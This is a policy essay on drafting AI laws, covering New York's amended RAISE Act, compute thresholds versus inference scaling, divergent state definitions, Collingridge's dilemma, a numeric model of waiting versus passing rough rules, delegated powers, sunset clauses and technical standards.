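When Bores introduced the RAISE Act, his memo called for companies to have a safety plan, let an outsider review it, protect staff who report risks, and disclose serious incidents. Legislators removed the outside audits and whistleblower protection before passing the bill in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

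New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass changes, known as chapter amendments. MultiState reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless California's text replaced it. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on a compromise, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate repealed the original article and inserted a new one.

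The amendments removed the rule on distilled models and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also defined large developers by revenue, as California does, instead of by spending on computing. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes several differences from California's law that survived. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million instead of $1 million.

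New York also copied California's definition of an incident. The original RAISE Act treated an event as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm and involved unauthorised access to a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting in ways no user had requested. The amended law uses SB 53's four narrower categories. The attack on Hugging Face exposed the gap in them less than four months after Hochul signed the amendments. New York's law will take effect in January 2027 with the same definition.

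New York can at least close the gap more easily. Cooley reports that the Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking powers and may consider extra reporting requirements, whereas California gave its agency no similar power.

### Why training compute became a weaker measure

In 2023 there were good reasons to use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Models improved predictably as developers used more of it, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists its other advantages: officials can count it, large training runs are hard to hide, and few companies make the necessary chips.

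Developers have since found more ways to improve a model without a larger training run. The most important is to use more computing at inference, the stage when a finished model answers questions. The model can reason longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times more computing at inference. At that rate, the smaller model could match a 10²⁶ model by using about 460 times more computing per answer, though its training would use only a hundredth of the threshold amount.

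The developer pays for the extra computing on every answer, which limits its use in a mass-market chatbot. But it may be affordable for a few valuable tasks, including some that worry legislators, such as finding a way into a bank's computer system.

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model takes on much of the large one's ability. If the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one 10²⁵, only the large one is over New York's threshold. The original RAISE Act would have covered the small one too, if distilling it had cost more than $5 million. The amended law counts the computation used in later training of the same model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to train the model it was distilled from or to run a model after training.

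*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that capability also comes from the software around a model, which can give it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. Ansari found that the American order, the EU's rules and Britain's emerging rules attached no obligations to inference. He still considers a training threshold useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but not enough to regulate AI on its own.

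Replacing the threshold based on training operations would be difficult. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models given further training that lets them benefit from heavy inference. Legislators would have to define that kind of training, and their definition might cover many ordinary models. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control inference directly. Fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products, but none was adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the models itself. Monitoring individual questions would also intrude on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

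In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability instead of the old number. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers may voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days. The drafters had no need for the old measure because they started from cybersecurity, which also led them to give the question to a different agency.

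The new test fits the danger better, but it is classified, so developers can't run it themselves and have to ask officials whether their models qualify. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a state that fines companies for breaking a rule needs a test they can apply themselves. This is a good reason to keep some compute threshold, but not to fix the figure at 10²⁶ in the statute. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors still used that figure seven weeks after Trump's order.

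### Bills with no common wording

Drafters of bills on labelling AI-generated content had no dominant text to copy, so their definitions of AI varied. Of the 43 bills and laws from 2022 to early 2025 that Fábrega and colleagues examined, six did not define AI, and another left the definition to a state elections board. Some used "AI" to mean only software that creates new content, while others used it in the OECD's much broader sense.

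The bills also defined AI-generated content differently. H 5450 covered only deceptive images, audio or video that would make a reasonable person believe somebody had said or done something they hadn't. A 7106 covered anything that "was produced by or includes any synthetic media". A fake video of a mayor taking a bribe would fall under both. An artificial mountain view in a holiday advert would probably fall only under A 7106.

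The duties could also apply to different people. A 3050's term "AI-generating entity" is broad enough to include a newspaper that illustrates an article with an image generator, while California's AB 3211 defined a provider as whoever makes or substantially modifies the generator.

Some of this variety reflects different aims. A legislator who wants to protect elections has no reason to regulate holiday adverts, so a single definition might serve both aims badly. But H 5450 also shows that borrowing a definition can cause problems. The bill is about fake pictures and recordings, yet its definition of AI follows the OECD's 2019 wording, which lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as the things AI produces and leaves out content.

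### The case for sharing an imperfect wording

Companies that operate in several states benefit when the laws match. A firm with 40 products has to make 120 judgements instead of 40 if three states define AI differently. Differing definitions also make contracts harder to write. Much Shelist's *The Patchwork Problem* advises firms to specify whether "AI systems" includes statistical models and rule-based software, because a supplier could otherwise become responsible for products it doesn't regard as AI.

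Cooley thinks New York's alignment with California makes a single compliance programme feasible, although companies must still allow for the differences. Illinois has since adopted a definition of catastrophic risk that is virtually identical to both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "what is essentially a national framework". Shared wording also lets courts consult relevant rulings from other states and regulators compare results. If New York received many more incident reports than California under the same definition, officials could look for the cause in deadlines or enforcement.

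This argument is strongest for general definitions of AI. A bank can tolerate some doubt about the OECD's wording if a separate list of uses determines most of its duties, as in the EU's AI Act. The argument is weaker for the 10²⁶ threshold, which by itself determines whether a model is a frontier model. It is weakest for the definition of an incident, because when every state uses the same one, an event that one regulator misses will probably be missed by the others too. A state with a different definition might have received a report on the Hugging Face attack and shared it.

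Some of the savings don't require identical wording. New York will let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that its regulator designates as substantially equivalent or stricter, and California has a similar provision. States could do the same with one another's rules, so that a company files one report under the stricter definition.

Legislators could also refer to a shared definition instead of copying it. If Congress had defined AI as whatever the OECD's current text covers, federal law would have changed in November 2023 without a vote in Congress. But an international body would have changed the reach of American law, and Boone raises a similar objection to letting the European Commission update the AI Act's list of techniques. Copying avoids that problem, but each legislature then has to notice when the original changes.

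## When is it worth waiting for a better bill?

Early wordings tend to last, so legislators might do better to wait until they know enough to write a good bill. But waiting leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and an industry may become harder to regulate as it grows. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

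### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that a government can easily change a technology in its early years but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Once these problems were clear, so much else depended on cars that change had become difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct control.

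Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting. A decision is easy to correct if mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice from his work, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding large systems with high fixed costs, even if that means losing some economies of scale. By this standard, a yearly reporting duty is a safer first law than a licensing system with its own agency, because legislators can drop it without closing an agency.

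Croy found that even a policy of staying flexible requires some ability to predict, since a government has to decide how much to spend on being able to correct mistakes. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody expected the pollution.

He also pointed out that ignorance is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. Likewise, in 2021 the European Commission could draw on decades of experience with credit scoring but had little evidence about chatbots. Legislators can therefore act early on the uses they understand without writing detailed rules for the others.

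### The pacing problem and its critics

The "pacing problem" is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes, who said that technology changes "exponentially" while social, economic and legal systems change "incrementally".

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects examples of laws that became outdated. In one, Congress tied its requirements for areas with too much ozone in the air to the ozone limit of the time, although the same statute told regulators to update the limit regularly. When they did so in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense. In an older case, from 1958, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists later found that about half of all chemicals did so at very high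 doses, but Congress didn't relax the rule until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, thought the image of a race misleading, because it treats law and technology as if each had a measurable position. Most inventions need no new law. The electric can opener required none, and, as she noted in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, killing someone with a new device is still murder. She found four kinds of legal problem that new technology does cause:

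- People may need special rules for something that was not possible before.
- Nobody may be sure how an existing rule applies.
- A rule may cover too much or too little.
- The reason for a rule may have disappeared.

This classification helps decide whether waiting is safe. Courts and regulators can often settle how an existing rule applies, so legislators can take time to improve the wording. If no rule covers a serious new danger, only legislators can fill the gap. Bennett Moses also doubted that "technology-neutral" drafting, which avoids naming particular techniques, could keep a law fair as technology changes. She put more trust in agencies, courts and law reform bodies, such as the Law Commissions that reviewed Britain's vehicle law.

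Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the future needs protection from the law. He says a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation, and the resulting rules are brittle and protect established companies. Colorado's 2024 AI law was brittle in this sense, since it had to be rewritten before it applied to anyone. The criticism fits Britain's insurance rules for self-driving cars badly, because they have survived two later rounds of drafting.

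### A rough rule now or a better one later

Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compare passing a law to making an investment. Legislators can't be sure of a law's benefits, and they can't recover the cost of making it if it turns out badly. They can put off the decision, but they lose the law's benefits in the meantime.

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors work together. Suppose legislators can pass a rough rule now or a better one in two years. The rough rule does 60 points of good in its first year and the better one does 100. Each loses 25% of its remaining value every year as technology changes. The last column of the table covers the case where legislators pass the rough rule now and replace it with the better one at the start of year three.

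| Year | Rough rule only | Wait for the better rule | Rough rule, then replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 3 | 34 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | 19 | 56 | 56 |
| Total | 183 | 231 | 336 |

Waiting for a better bill scores 231 points, while passing a rough rule now scores 183 if nobody replaces it. Replacing the rough rule later adds 153 points. If *q* is the chance of replacement, passing the rough rule now scores 183 + 153*q* on average, which is more than 231 when *q* is above about 31%.

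If the better bill has only an 80% chance of passing when legislators wait, instead of the certainty assumed so far, waiting is worth 185, and acting now is better when *q* is above about 1%. Waiting would be the right choice only if passing the rough rule cut the better bill's chances from 80% to almost nothing. Britain, Colorado and New York all replaced their first laws, so entrenchment is rarely that strong for a whole statute, though it can be for a single number or definition.

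Changing the other assumptions gives different thresholds.

| Assumption | Acting now wins if *q* exceeds, when the later bill is certain | When the later bill has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 31% | 1% |
| Replacing the rule costs 40 points | 43% | 2% |
| The comparison runs for ten years | 56% | 26% |
| The rough rule starts at 40 points instead of 60 | 61% | 35% |

Comparing the options over a longer period favours waiting, because a rough rule that isn't replaced does less good every year it lasts. The quality of the early rule matters even more than the length of the period, so the case for acting quickly is much weaker for a bill that few people understand than for one that is merely incomplete.

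The model assumes that the later rule will be better, but a successor can be weaker, as SB 53 was in several respects. A later rule that starts at only 60 points is worth 139 points over the remaining three years, less than the rough rule would be worth if passed immediately. The model also leaves out the possibility that an early rule does harm, in which case its points would be negative.

Legislators may learn from the early rule. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* allows for this in an extension of its model, and SB 53's first year is an example, since a real attack exposed the gap in the law's definition of an incident. Yearly averages also don't show rare disasters. If the rough rule would prevent a catastrophe that has a small chance of happening in the first two years, the 105 points it earns in that time understate its value.

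### How long the gaps have been

The table shows the time between the first bill and the start of the main duties, and what the technology could do at each point. Where the duties have not yet started, the last column describes the technology in late 2026.

| Rules | First bill | Duties start | Gap | Technology at the first bill | Technology at the start, or in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
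| New York, frontier models | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Early agents that could write code | Groups of agents that could break into another company's systems |
| California, frontier models | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | Chatbots that people directed step by step | Agents that could write and test software for hours |
| Colorado, automated decisions | April 2024 | January 2027 | 33 months | Scoring software, and chatbots that could summarise a CV | The same scoring software, and agents that could handle a whole application |
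| EU, high-risk AI | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months | Text generators that few people had used | Agents, and chatbots in everyday use |
| Britain, self-driving vehicles | February 2017 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | Over 10 years | Driver assistance | Driverless taxis in the United States |

METR, one of the groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, measures this progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can finish about half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. At the faster rate, a length of five minutes when Wiener introduced SB 1047 would have grown to about four and a half hours by the time SB 53 took effect.

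This measure is a poor guide to some of the technology these laws cover. A loan scorer works much as it did in 2021, so a law about loan scoring loses its value slowly. In the example above, if neither rule lost any value, the rough rule and the later one would tie at 300 points, and waiting would gain nothing even if the later bill were certain to pass. The case for waiting is weakest for stable uses of AI and stronger for frontier models, though frontier models are also where two years without any rule could be most dangerous.

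Much of the delay came after the laws passed. The EU took about 40 months to turn its proposal into law, and the high-risk duties will start about 40 months after that. Colorado passed its first law within weeks, so nearly all of its 33-month delay came afterwards.

Legislators who pass a rough law quickly and then postpone it lose most of the benefit of speed, because the law's advantage over waiting comes in the first two years. If its duties don't start until year three, acting now is never better than waiting for a bill that is certain to pass. If the later bill has only an 80% chance of passing, acting now is better only when the chance of replacing the rough law exceeds 70%.

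### Delegated powers and "skeleton" bills

Because passing another bill is slow and uncertain, legislators might avoid much of the dilemma over whether to wait by passing a law that officials can update. They could act early and leave the details until more is known.

Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, checked eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against 14 features that make a law easier to adapt. The European Commission can change some details of these laws without new legislation, but usually not the central definitions. The 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI in an annex that the Commission could amend, but the final Act doesn't include that annex. In all eight laws, only the Commission can start a formal revision. A national regulator that notices a problem first can advise the Commission but can't make it act.

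Schrepel also warns that letting officials change rules at will threatens legal certainty. In Britain, critics have made a similar complaint about "skeleton" bills, which contain little policy and let ministers fill in the rest through regulations. In November 2021, two House of Lords committees published reports on the practice, *Democracy Denied?* and *Government by Diktat*, objecting that ministers were taking over decisions that belonged to Parliament.

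Parliament scrutinises regulations much less closely than bills. MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject them as a whole, and when the committees reported, the Commons had not rejected any since 1979. An MP who disliked one word in a set of regulations could not propose a replacement, whereas Richard Fuller could do so for "monitored" in a bill in 2017. A skeleton bill also lets ministers seek Parliament's approval before they have worked out their policy. The committees wanted such bills to be rare and ministers to justify each one.

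Ministers argue that nobody can write detailed rules for a technology that is still changing. This is a fair defence of leaving technical detail to regulations, but not of leaving out whom a law covers, as Canada's AI bill did. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 falls in between, because it leaves most of the rules to ministers but sets the safety standard itself.

Delegated powers don't guarantee speed either. A power to update a law by regulation saves the time needed to pass a bill, but someone still has to draft the regulations and consult on them, and those under the 2024 Act have not yet been written.

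### Reviews on a timetable

Nearly all the laws Schrepel examined require reviews, typically every three to five years. The AI Act goes further, requiring the Commission to assess its lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and most of the rest every four years. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, won't have its first review until 2030.

A review is useful only if somebody can act on it. California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions ends in a recommendation that legislators can ignore. Schrepel criticises the Cyber Resilience Act for not telling the Commission to propose amendments after its review, but this matters less because the Commission can propose amendments to any EU law at any time.

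Few laws say what should prompt a change. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) found that six of eight EU laws set no concrete measure and rely on phrases such as "where appropriate". A better clause might require a review whenever a model below the compute threshold matches the test results of one above it.

A proposal in JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, would make such changes automatic. Legislators would pass rules now that apply only if AI later has particular effects. This would avoid a second vote, but legislators would have to describe the trigger in advance, the kind of prediction Collingridge thought impossible. SB 53's definition of an incident was in effect such a trigger, and it shows the risk of having to write one in advance.

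### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) shows that many colonial legislatures in America had committees to report on expiring laws, and that the first Congress put an expiry date on its import tax. Elbridge Gerry argued in that Congress that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could block a later repeal. With one, the law's supporters have to get a new bill through every stage to keep it.

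Gersen recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, such as terrorism after 2001, because legislators know little when they first act and can use what they have learned when the law comes up for renewal. Lawfare, a site on law and security, similarly argues that AI rules should be renewed only if evidence supports them. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing that expiry dates don't tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. According to an article in JOLT Digest, a temporary law can become permanent without a real test if the political mood changes or the evaluation leaves out important facts.

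The evidence on whether sunset laws work is mixed. Many American states adopted them for their agencies after Colorado did so in 1976, and several later repealed or weakened them. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study of about 60 years of state data, which linked adoption to a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. An effect that large from reviewing agencies is hard to believe, and it shrank considerably when the researchers left out states without a good comparison. It is more plausible that the gains came mostly from the first reviews, which cleared out the weakest agencies, and depended on a real threat of closure.

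Expiry dates may also make a law easier to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to stop it. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this in an experiment with 1,639 American adults. Each participant read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or the health of people with public insurance. The experiment varied the law's political leaning (liberal, conservative or neither) and its expiry date (none, fixed, or dependent on an evaluation).

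Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants were members of the public in 2019, when Republicans held the White House, so the result may not apply to legislators or to other periods. Few AI bills divide people as neatly as the ones in the experiment, but the result is a reason not to assume an expiry date will win over opponents.

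The waiting calculation shows when an expiry date would help. Suppose the rough rule expires after two years. If the better bill passes, the expiry date makes no difference, but if it fails, people lose the 78 points that the rough rule would still have provided. If the better bill had a 31% chance of replacing the rough rule without the expiry date, the date has to raise that chance to about 55% to be worthwhile. That is a large increase to expect in Congress, where only about one measure in 70 gets through.

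In Colorado, a law's start date gave companies a reason to negotiate. An expiry date can also remove that reason, because companies that dislike the law only need to block its renewal. If companies want the expiring rule, like the three-year ban on state laws in the June 2026 House draft, the expiry date gives them a reason to negotiate.

### Technical standards

Legislators can also write a general duty into the law and leave the technical tests to standards bodies, which can revise a standard without a new statute. The main weakness is that the standards can arrive late, as with the EU's high-risk duties. A law can avoid this delay by accepting existing frameworks, as Colorado's 2024 law did.

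Standards can become entrenched too. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the work of one leading authority on lead, Robert Kehoe, came to determine an exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Collingridge blamed such errors partly on a few experts dominating a field and on unequal funding, which gives some interests far more expertise than others. AI has the same problem because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them. A legislature that relies on standards therefore needs to pay for independent experts to help write them, and to let regulators set a temporary test if the standards body misses its deadline.
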